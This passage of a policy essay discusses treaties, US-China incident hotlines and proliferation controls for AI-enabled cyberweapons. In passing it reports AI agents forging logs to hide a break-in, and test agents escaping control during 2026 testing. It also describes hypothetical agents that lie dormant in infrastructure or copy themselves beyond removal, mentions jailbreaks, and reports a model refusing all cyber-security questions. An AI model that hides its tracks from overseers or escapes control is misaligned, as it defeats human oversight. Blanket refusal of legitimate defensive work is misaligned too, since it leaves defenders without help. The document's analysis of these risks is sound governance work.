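The independent proposals do not cover speech. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism and cybersecurity official, and Robert Knake proposed a Cyber War Limitation Treaty in their 2010 book *Cyber War*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a Digital Geneva Convention in February 2017. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argued in detail in 2018 for an International Cyberwar Convention. The retired general John Allen proposed a wider set of agreements on military AI that would also cover cyberattacks in *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

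The most recent proposal is the only one mainly about AI agents. Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon, both of IAPS, published it in Foreign Affairs in April 2026. They argue that autonomous agents are a new category of threat that existing legal frameworks were not designed to address, according to IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*. Lara Translate's *Cyberwar's New Frontier*, a machine-made summary of the article, says they want Washington and Beijing to promise each other not to let agents autonomously attack critical infrastructure.

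| Proposal | What it would ban | Whom it would bind | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and Knake | First use of cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, unless the two countries are already at war; hidden access or destructive code left there in peacetime; tampering with banks' data at any time | States, which would also have to stop attacks from their territory | A centre for exchanging information, a duty to assist victims, and penalties for states that refuse |
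| Microsoft | Attacks on technology companies, other private firms and critical infrastructure; hoarding of software flaws | Governments | An independent body that investigates attacks and publishes its evidence |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | First use of cyberweapons, or their use against certain targets such as civilian ones | States, including for groups that they direct | A joint body for attribution, and countermeasures that members authorise together |
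| Allen | Unprovoked disruption of power grids, broadband, financial networks and medical facilities; theft of vital commercial data | Democracies and their rivals, including China and Russia | Exchanges of information and periodic site inspections |
| Rosen and Kraprayoon | Autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure | The United States and China | Rules for reporting major incidents, and shared tools for managing crises |

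Microsoft's proposal asked the most of governments, requiring them to report software flaws to the makers instead of keeping them for their own use, and to show restraint in developing cyberweapons. Microsoft is one of the companies that would have received the reports and the protection. Intelligence services would have lost many of the flaws they rely on, which is probably why the idea made little progress as a treaty.

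The word "unprovoked" leaves a loophole in Allen's ban. Governments that attack each other's networks can nearly always point to an earlier intrusion, so each could claim that the other had provoked it. Clarke and Knake were more careful. Under their treaty, a state could respond in kind only after a cyberattack by the other party or once a shooting war had begun. They also left espionage legal because they assumed no major power would give it up.

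Rosen and Kraprayoon's proposal would need only two governments to agree, which makes it the easiest to negotiate. It would not bind Russia, whose hackers also use AI, or criminal groups.

### Why a ban on use might work

Supporters of a treaty argue that a ban on using cyberweapons against civilian targets does not require counting the weapons. This is their reply to critics, who often reject a treaty because nobody can count copies of a program. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni develops the argument by comparing cyberweapons with nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike would do irreparable damage and might destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, so Washington and Moscow needed to know about each other's missiles in advance. If a missile had been launched, neither would have had to ask who sent it. The victim of a cyberattack can usually repair its systems and respond weeks later, so it does not need an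 inventory of the attacker's tools, but it does need to find out who the attacker was.

Checking would therefore start with an investigation after an attack. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's joint attribution body borrows from the treaty banning nuclear tests. That treaty is not yet in force, but its international network, planned at 337 facilities, already collects data and shares the analysis with every member. A country that cannot trace an intrusion by itself would have a reason to join, and other governments would be more likely to believe a joint finding than one by the victim alone. But members would have to share evidence that their intelligence services normally keep secret, and investigators face further problems in establishing what an AI agent did and for whom.

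The comparison also assumes that the victim can withstand the first attack, which has been true of cyberattacks so far. If one operator could use agents to attack thousands of utilities at once, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues think possible, a government might not want to wait for an investigation before responding.

A treaty would also make it easier for several governments to respond together. When an agent closes a hospital by accident, France and Britain can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether anyone has broken the law, because they disagree about sovereignty in cyberspace. If both had joined a treaty that explicitly protected hospitals and covered accidents, they would only have to settle the facts. The treaty could also settle who may respond. Estonia declared in 2019 that states that have not been attacked may take countermeasures on behalf of one that has, and France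 rejected that view the same year. This matters to small countries with no cyber force of their own. A treaty that authorised joint countermeasures would let their allies act for them without first winning the legal argument.

Clarke has also argued that a government's intentions are clearer when it breaks an explicit promise than when it violates a vague norm, which it can claim to have read differently.

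### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an invented illustration, which no government has proposed. It is deliberately narrow and applies between two countries:

> In peacetime, neither party shall release an AI agent to disrupt the other party's electric power, water or hospital systems.

In September 2015 the United States and China were negotiating a similar commitment, according to Roll Call's *U.S. China Negotiating Cyber Arms Agreement* (2015), which relayed a New York Times report. Each would pledge not to be the first to use cyberweapons to cripple the other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The pledge could have covered power stations, banks, mobile networks and hospitals. When the two presidents met that week, they announced a different commitment, on the theft of commercial secrets.

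An older model, in CISAC's *Weighing the Case For a Convention to Limit Cyberwarfare*, would have covered only attacks intended to cause widespread, long-lasting or severe disruption. The illustrative clause has no such threshold. Patients can die while a single emergency department is closed, and short disruptions can matter in other sectors too. In a scenario in *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Chinese agents close West Coast ports for roughly three to five days, long enough to delay American forces and supplies in a crisis. A lawyer could argue that the closure was neither widespread nor long-lasting. The illustrative clause would not cover it either, because ports are not on its list.

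The list has to be short because somebody has to define each item. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains that a treaty that only required governments to protect their own infrastructure could let each of them decide what counted. A ban on attacking other countries' infrastructure would need more specific wording. Power, water and hospitals are on almost every country's list. The parties could also mark protected systems so that an AI agent could recognise and avoid them. In the EastWest Institute's *Towards Rules for Governing Cyber Conflict*, Russian and American experts examined how to apply the humanitarian rules of war to computer networks. The drawback of marking is that it would also help criminals find hospitals' systems.

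The term "AI agent" is also a problem, because a victim looking at its damaged systems may not be able to tell whether a person or a program gave the commands, and an attacker could always claim it was a person. The clause would work better if it banned the disruption by any digital means, as Allen's ban does.

Espionage is legal under the clause, since an agent that copies a hospital's research files or the plans of a power grid disrupts nothing. Many supporters of a treaty accept this because they doubt that any large state would sign otherwise. Elliott, who wrote the CISAC model, likewise separated attacks from intelligence gathering, which he called cyberexploitation.

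The permission becomes a problem when the intruder stays in the network. By the American account, Volt Typhoon gained access to infrastructure but disrupted nothing, so China could say it had kept to the clause. AI agents would make this worse. In the text reprinted in QOSHE's *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), Rosen and Kraprayoon expect that agents could embed themselves in critical sectors and lie dormant before deleting data on a large scale. A conventional implant has to contain or download code for the damage it will do, but a dormant agent might need only a new instruction, so investigators who found it might learn very little about its purpose.

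Clarke and Knake proposed banning the hidden access itself. A victim can find an implant in its own network without inspecting anyone else's, and a water plant holds few secrets that an intelligence service needs in peacetime. The parties would still give something up. American operators have reportedly placed code in Russia's power grid, and a government that expects to fight a war may regard such access as a deterrent.

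The clause also does not cover an agent that escapes control. If an intelligence service sends an agent to spy on a ministry and the agent forces a hospital to close, the service did not release it "to disrupt" the hospital. Operators have lost control of conventional malware before. The NotPetya attack on Ukraine in 2017, which Western governments attribute to Russia, spread around the world and paralysed companies in Russia too.

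Space law offers a way to deal with accidents. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a spacecraft must pay for damage it causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. States are also liable for private launches. A similar rule for AI agents would make the United States liable for accidents like those several American companies had during testing in 2026. Most of the leading developers are American, so the United States would take on more of this risk than any other country. The parties would also have to decide which state would be liable for an agent that someone in a third country built from an open-weight Chinese model.

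Attacks by criminals are harder still. At the July 2026 UN session, several governments said the lines between state operations, criminal groups and activist hackers were increasingly blurred, according to UNIDIR's *GM summaries*. If a ransomware gang uses an agent to shut down a hospital, the clause applies only if a state released the agent through the gang. Proving that takes evidence of orders or control, which a careful government would not put in writing. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni discusses a duty of care as one solution. A state would have to take reasonable measures against attackers on its territory, and other states could act against it if it repeatedly failed to.

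With these changes, the clause might read:

> In peacetime, neither party shall disrupt the other's electric power, water or hospital systems by digital means, or keep hidden access to them. Each party shall pay for damage to these systems by any AI agent that its agencies or companies release, and shall take reasonable measures to stop attacks on them from its territory.

The second version would protect a hospital much better, but it would be much harder for governments to sign. The strongest cyber powers would have to give up access they already have and answer for companies and criminals they do not fully control. The first version would require them to give up little, because few governments plan to shut down a foreign hospital in peacetime. It might still be worth having as a legal limit, but Volt Typhoon, the test accidents of 2026 and most ransomware would not have violated it.

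### What the cybercrime treaties achieved

Governments have already negotiated two large binding treaties about computers, both on crime. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001, and about 80 states have joined, including the United States and Japan. Members must criminalise hacking and related acts, give police the power to preserve and seize electronic evidence, and help with one another's investigations, partly through 24-hour contact points. Many countries that never joined have used the convention as a model for their laws.

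Russia refused to join, objecting in particular to an article that lets police obtain data stored in another member country without asking that country's government, as long as a person with the legal authority to disclose the data agrees. Russia campaigned for a UN treaty instead, and in 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiations, over the objections of the United States and the EU. Five years later, the Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime by consensus. In October 2025, 72 states signed it in Hanoi, including Russia, China and many EU members, but not the United States. The convention takes effect after 40 states have ratified it.

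Rivals can agree on a binding cyber treaty, and in this case they did so while Russia was at war in Ukraine. They also narrowed the broad idea of information security. Russia had wanted to include offences such as extremism and incitement, but negotiators dropped most of them.

Governments found it easier to agree on crime because the treaties restrain private people. Each government promises to prosecute hackers on its own territory, which it usually wants to do anyway, and it can refuse a request for help if it thinks its security is at stake. A government that joins gets help from foreign police, and neither convention limits what its intelligence services or armed forces may do abroad.

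The conventions also deal with dual use in a way that would not work between states. Under the Budapest Convention, making or selling a hacking tool is a crime if the person intends it for an offence, and authorised security testing is exempt. A court can judge that intent from a suspect's messages, payments and seized computers. No court has that kind of access to an intelligence service, so a treaty that allowed states to hold AI agents for defence but not attack would leave each government to vouch for its own intentions.

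The UN convention may nevertheless be where binding rules on AI first appear. Its members can consider additional protocols once 60 states have joined. In August 2026 Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, called for one to prevent terrorists from using new technologies, according to RAPSI's *Постпред РФ при ООН призвал принять протокол к Конвенции по киберпреступности* (2026). Antipov reports in *Нейросети и игровые чаты под прицелом ООН* (2026) that in November Russia proposed international liability for the criminal use of AI. Both conventions already make it a crime to break into a computer, with or without AI, so a protocol would be most useful if it settled who is liable when an AI agent commits an offence that nobody ordered. Western governments will probably check any Russian draft for the content offences they kept out of the convention in 2024. The headline of Antipov's report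 suggests they would have reason to, since it mentions chats in online games alongside neural networks.

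## The case for hotlines and incident notification between the United States and China

Two governments that refuse to give up a weapon may still want to avoid a fight neither intended. On this view, the United States and China can agree on how to warn each other when an AI agent causes trouble, even if they don't settle which agents to ban. Such an agreement would need no inspectors or definition of a cyberweapon, and each side could keep all its weapons. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings, but they have published almost nothing about how it would work.

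### How a warning could prevent a mistaken response

Suppose an AI agent gets into an American military network that carries data from missile-warning satellites. The officers on watch see it collecting passwords and moving towards the computers that relay the warnings, and they trace it to a server in China. China's armed forces may have sent it to blind the satellites before an attack. A Chinese intelligence service may have sent it to copy documents elsewhere, and it strayed. Or a Chinese company may have been testing a model and left an internet connection open, as American companies did in 2026. For the first few minutes, these cases look much the same from inside the network. The officers may not be able to rely on the network's logs either. OpenAI's agents forged logs to cover their tracks when they broke into Hugging Face, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI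 safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.

These officers can't take weeks to investigate, as most victims of a cyberattack can, because if the attack is real they may soon lose their warning of missiles. But if they disable the server and the Chinese network behind it, officials in Beijing who know nothing about the agent will see an unprovoked American attack. Security experts from both countries described this danger in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They said that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

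A message from Beijing could change whether the United States hits back, without either side giving up any weapon. In an invented example, American officials put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 percent, and they think that waiting through a real attack would be four times as bad as hitting back by mistake. They should then hit back whenever the chance of an attack is above 20 percent, so without further information they would hit back. If Beijing reports that the agent is out of control, and this lowers their estimate to below 10 percent, they should wait.

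The message would work better if it contained facts the victim could check, such as the addresses the agent was using, the accounts it had created and when its operators would shut it down. If the agent then stopped on time, the victim would have some evidence that its operators wanted it stopped.

This remains a prediction, since no publicly known cyber operation has brought two nuclear powers close to war. But a hotline costs little, so its supporters do not have to show that such a crisis is likely.

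### The talks of 2026

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no substantive agreement, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI then lapsed for two years.

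Trump and Xi agreed to resume intergovernmental talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to China's foreign ministry (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks (Quartz, 2026). They took four months to begin. China wanted technical discussions instead of political ones and needed time to decide which ministries to send.

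By early September the Americans had made cyberattacks their top priority. According to The Jerusalem Post, an anonymous source told Reuters that Washington wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed attacks. Washington had also suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information that would help prevent such attacks, and it was worried about a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Beijing had other priorities and hoped to reopen the export controls that keep advanced chips out of China, according to a Nikkei report cited by Stan (2026) in *What the US-China AI talks are really about*. These accounts all came from unnamed people, and a White House official denied that any AI meeting was planned for mid-September.

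The two sides met anyway, as part of trade talks in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit. On September 20, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He explained that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparent", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). China's state news agency reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues. Its commerce ministry later called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

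The leaders met in Washington later that week, and each government then published a few sentences on AI. Both described a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The wording differs in three places:

- The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish it.
- The next exchange was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.
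- The Americans called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and wrote that both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese text kept "artificial intelligence".

The last difference could matter because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The simple program that Russian hackers used against Ukraine in 2025 would not qualify. The White House seems to use the term for AI in general, but it has not said whether an incident with an ordinary model would count.

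Neither text mentions cyberattacks or the idea that laboratories should police themselves. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

On November 10 Bessent said the two countries would keep competing over AI but had to work together to avoid misunderstandings. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China had not publicly mentioned model testing as a topic.

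There is no public sign that the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had announced a date. Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19 and discussed AI along with trade, Taiwan and Iran. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It does not mention a session of the dialogue or the incident channel. Trump told NBC News that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump* (2026).

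The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved when AI is used in military decisions, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark about human control, and the governments have not published a joint text.

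Bessent's version would restrain few cyber operations even if China accepted it, because governments do not usually consider espionage a major military action. Yet an agent sent to spy is the most likely to cause a misunderstanding. Human involvement can also be slight. In the 2025 espionage campaign, operators approved attacks after a few minutes' review.

The Board of Trade, which began at the same May summit, has moved faster than the AI channel. It held its first meeting by video on November 13, and its working group on agriculture is due to meet soon (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives them another chance to open the AI channel.

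### What the two governments have not decided

As of mid-November, neither government had published a threshold for sending an alert, a gap that Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* the day after the announcement. A low threshold would fill the channel with routine reports, since both countries' networks are under constant attack. If the threshold were high, a government might wait until it was sure that an incident was serious, which could take longer than the other side's officers have to respond.

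Bessent has spoken of each government reporting incidents that involve its own models. That covers an American company's test that goes wrong, but it is less clear what should happen when criminals in a third country use a Chinese open-weight model in an attack, which the Chinese government may know nothing about. China might also want warnings about incidents that Americans would not regard as security matters, such as AI-generated political messages, because its officials consider AI's risks to Communist Party rule as well as to international peace. That would revive the old disagreement over "information security".

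Who would staff the channel is also an open question. Trade negotiators have coordinated the AI talks on both sides because, as Fudan University explained in May, they already meet often. They may be good at getting an agreement signed, but a Treasury official would not know whether an American intelligence service had an agent in a Chinese network. Someone who knew this, or could quickly find out, would have to be on duty at all hours. Leaving the channel with the trade teams would also make it easier for either government to suspend it during a dispute over tariffs or chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

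The arms control department of China's foreign ministry is an obvious office to handle hotlines and incident notification, because it has a formal responsibility for AI and also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, responsibility for AI is spread across the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, as AsiaOne reported.

The governments also haven't explained what either side should do after an alert. The receiving government might hold its fire for a set time, or only promise to read the message. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for an alert and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical fault for an attack.

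A government also cannot report an incident it does not know about. Companies took months to notice some of the 2026 test intrusions, so each country would need domestic rules requiring companies to watch for such accidents and report them immediately.

### Why this is not arms control

The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) regards the dialogue and the channel in the September agreement as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, published in the online national security magazine War on the Rocks, she argues that the agreement would not slow either country's work on AI or change the balance of power between them. It also has no provisions for verification or enforcement.

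This modest description helps explain why the two governments could agree. Both treat AI as central to their rivalry and expect large military benefits from it. Both also fear accidents, especially where AI is involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. In a 2021 position paper, China listed strategic miscalculation and escalation among the dangers of military AI. A hotline addresses the fear of accidents without restricting the competition. Because neither side promises to limit anything, neither has to inspect the other's arsenal.

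Some experts also want limits on use. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published a pair of proposals in September 2026, which AsiaOne summarised. Sisson and Jiang have both taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 and that helps inform the official talks.

Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, because an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might be unable to tell. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously or to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human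 control", so that the two governments cannot use the term for very different amounts of autonomy. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting suggests that Jiang is right to worry about this.

Jiang also proposed a separate military hotline for AI incidents. He worries about a chain of automated responses in which one country's defensive AI reacts to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the reaction for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. A government could use the hotline to report that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

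The hotline and the rule on human control would support each other. If both governments promised that a person would approve any attack on nuclear command systems, a hotline report that an agent had acted alone would be easier to believe. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

### Two earlier arrangements

The United States has tried this approach once with the Soviet Union and once with Russia, and both attempts are relevant to AI agents. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed and harassed each other. An American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in 1967, and a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea near an American aircraft carrier in 1968. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. In 2013, presidents Obama and Putin set up a channel for cyber incidents, often called the cyber hotline.

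| | Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | US-Russian cyber hotline (2013) | US-Chinese AI channel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Dangerous encounters on the high seas, and advance notice of hazardous exercises | Cyber incidents that raise national security concerns | "AI" or "SI" incidents, which nobody has defined |
| Who communicates | Ships by agreed signals, and naval attachés after an incident | A White House official and a deputy head of Russia's Security Council, technical teams, and the two countries' nuclear risk reduction centres | Not announced |
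| Rules of behaviour | Ships must keep clear of each other and must not simulate attacks | None | None |
| Regular contact | A meeting of the two navies every year | A working group, which stopped in 2014 | A dialogue without a published schedule |

The naval agreement was seriously tested within eighteen months, when roughly 150 American and Soviet naval vessels crowded into the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. By most accounts both fleets largely kept to the rules on manoeuvring, even though Soviet ships rehearsed attacks on American carriers. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped. But the agreement could not prevent deliberate collisions. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

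The cyber hotline did worse. Russia seized Crimea less than a year after the agreement, and the United States suspended the working group that supported it. On October 31, 2016, when stolen Democratic emails had already been leaking for months, the Obama administration used the link between the nuclear risk reduction centres to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. According to later American press accounts, Moscow confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the vote, denying everything. American officials saw no attack on the vote count, though nobody can show that the message prevented one.

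The message sent over the line in 2016 arrived and someone acknowledged it, but it did not help, because Washington was complaining about something Moscow was doing on purpose. A channel for incidents works best when both sides want the incident to stop, as the naval crews usually did. The 2016 case is therefore weak evidence of how the two governments would have handled a runaway program.

The 1972 agreement had two other advantages. Warships fly flags, so each captain knew whose ship was in the way, and the navies had written down which manoeuvres were dangerous. An AI agent in a network carries no such identification, and the September texts contain no rules of behaviour, though Sisson's and Jiang's proposals would supply some. The notice of hazardous exercises has no close equivalent either, since no intelligence service will announce its next intrusion.

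### Objections and replies

Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in AsiaOne, blames a rigid hierarchy in which nobody talks to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days.

Supporters can reply that the government whose AI agent had strayed would place the call itself and would have a strong reason to hurry. In 2023, by contrast, the Americans called to ask about a Chinese operation that had already become a public embarrassment. The reply meets only part of the objection, because the officer who has to send the warning works in the same hierarchy as the one who did not pick up. Leaders would have to authorise duty officers in advance to send a few standard messages. Jiang's "still under investigation" would be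 a good candidate, since it admits nothing. Practice would also help. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

An attacker could also use the channel to lie, reporting a runaway agent to gain time while a deliberate attack continued. Suppose, as in the invented example, that American officials put the chance of an attack at 30 percent, and that a government that had not ordered an attack would send a warning nine times out of ten. If an attacker would send a false warning just as often, the officials would learn nothing and should stay at 30 percent. If attackers would lie only two times out of ten, the warning would lower the estimate to about 9 percent. A warning would still justify waiting as long as attackers lied less than about half the time.

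Governments have some reason not to send false warnings over a hotline, because a lie would gain them only a few minutes and the other side would probably never trust the channel again. But a government that had decided on war might not care about losing that trust, so officials would reasonably give less weight to a warning sent during a confrontation over Taiwan. Warnings are likely to be most believable in calm periods, when a mistaken response is also least likely.

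Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than lying. If an intelligence service's AI agent strays from a ministry's network into a missile-warning network, the service could not send an honest alert without admitting that it was spying on the ministry. It might prefer to stay silent and hope nobody notices. One remedy would be to let governments send technical details about an agent without saying who released it. The receiving government would guess, but it would have the information it needed to stop the agent.

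Finally, a hotline might take the place of real limits. Leaders can announce one at a summit without giving anything up, and Bessent has already listed the understanding on human involvement among the main achievements of Trump's trip. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The historical record does not suggest that hotlines displace arms limits. Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. They signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, one day before their first treaty limiting missile defences. Their 2013 cyber hotline led to no limits. In the first two cases, the governments wanted limits for other reasons and were already negotiating them. In 2026, Trump and Xi were not negotiating limits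 on AI-enabled cyberweapons, so a hotline could not have displaced such talks.

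## The case for restricting who can obtain the capability

Hotlines between governments don't help against ransomware gangs, so some analysts want governments to focus on restricting who can obtain AI-enabled cyberweapons. They accept that the United States, China and Russia will keep theirs. But all three would probably prefer that criminals, terrorists and hostile smaller states not have them, and rivals have built lasting agreements on shared interests like this before. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together during the Cold War. It let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred the other members from acquiring them.

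A company or government can also impose supply controls on its own, without waiting for a treaty. The main doubt is how long these controls can remain effective, since software is easy to copy.

### Containment instead of a ban

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue for this approach because they expect that states will build autonomous cyber-agents and that a ban would fail. They first argue that such agents are feasible, using the "Cyber Kill Chain", a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven stages. They found AI tools that could already handle, with little or no help, every stage except the last, in which the agent has to decide for itself what to do inside a messy real network. They thought the remaining work was mostly fitting the tools together. The Chinese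 espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed later that year went some way towards doing this.

They expect armed forces to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these gives a state leverage over its enemies. A small state might also set up an agent to retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership or cut it off from the internet. This "cyber dead hand" would cost far less than a nuclear arsenal. Competition would push governments to deploy agents before testing them properly.

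A runaway drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but an agent that escaped control could spread copies or pieces of itself across computers in many countries and replace any that defenders removed. Defenders could never be sure they had found them all. Dubber and Lazar think removing the agent might mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications infrastructure. They use "catastrophe" to mean disasters at least on the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami.

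The claim about copying is the weakest part of the argument, because the strongest models need so much memory. The Chinese company Moonshot describes its Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model in the three-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). At four bits per parameter, such a model takes up 1.5 terabytes, enough to fill about nineteen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so it could not run on a few hijacked webcams. Dubber and Lazar concede that spreading a model over many machines would slow it down, but they expect engineers to solve this within a few years. They also point out that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without anyone noticing in time.

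Supporters of restricting access doubt a ban would work, partly because cyberweapons are cheap, easy to deny and especially useful to small states. Verification is difficult too, since an exploit loses its value once its owner reveals it. Code also spreads by copying, unlike enriched uranium. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. A month later, hackers whom Washington and London link to North Korea used one of them in WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals. Criminals and rogue states would ignore a ban, which might also make defenders less careful.

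Some of these objections also count against export controls. If criminals can get leaked code within weeks, a rule about who may receive it will not stop them for long. Dubber and Lazar therefore combine limits on proliferation with two other kinds of protection:

- **Counter-proliferation.** Governments should not hand agents to proxy groups, and should avoid operations that could leak advanced hacking tools. Researchers should weigh the risks before publishing systems that can carry out whole intrusions.
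- **Defensive research.** Defenders need software that notices unusual behaviour on a network, decoy systems that lure an agent to where researchers can study it, and ways to corrupt the data it relies on.
- **Resilience.** Utilities should divide their networks into separate parts, keep manual controls that work without computers, and store vital records offline.

A water company can do the last of these whatever other countries do, and it would also help against ordinary ransomware.

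### Holding models back

A developer can limit who gets a model by releasing it in stages. Anthropic first limited its Mythos models to selected organisations, then publicly released Fable 5, which had the same underlying capabilities but more safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In June OpenAI likewise limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers. In both cases the developer runs the model on its own computers, so it can refuse requests, watch for attacks and close accounts.

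The safeguards slow attackers down but do not keep all of them out. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that probably no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round safeguards. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow in scope or very resource-intensive to develop, and it kept customers' data for thirty days to find and stop attacks.

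Safeguards also hinder defenders. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Ferren, a former US defence official, reports complaints that Fable 5 refused all questions about cyber security and passed users to weaker models. He wants as many defenders as possible to have these tools, even if some attackers get them too. He also mentions reports that unauthorised people had already gained access to restricted models.

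A thief who copies a model's parameters, or weights, can run it without safeguards or monitoring. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security against this. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, but stopping a leading intelligence service takes the fourth or fifth. As of 2024, no company had reached the third level, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

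### Earlier rules for hacking tools

Governments were trying to control the trade in hacking tools long before AI agents existed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996, is an informal group of about forty countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each member controls exports of the listed items under its own law. Russia is a member, but China and Israel are not. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold surveillance software to repressive governments, the group added tools for "intrusion software" to its lists.

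They defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that also extracts data, changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The control covered the products that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. That way, a company selling a spyware system would need a licence, but a traveller with an infected phone would not.

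Security researchers objected that this definition covers exploits no matter who writes them. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's software. The company needs to know how an attacker could exploit the flaw, but the explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher might need a licence to send it.

The US Commerce Department alarmed researchers further with a broad draft rule in May 2015. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Japan that it had sponsored because of the legal uncertainty. The department dropped the draft after receiving more than 260 comments, most of them critical.

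In December 2017, the Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and they narrowed "operation" of intrusion software to "command and control". The United States brought the revised controls into force in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

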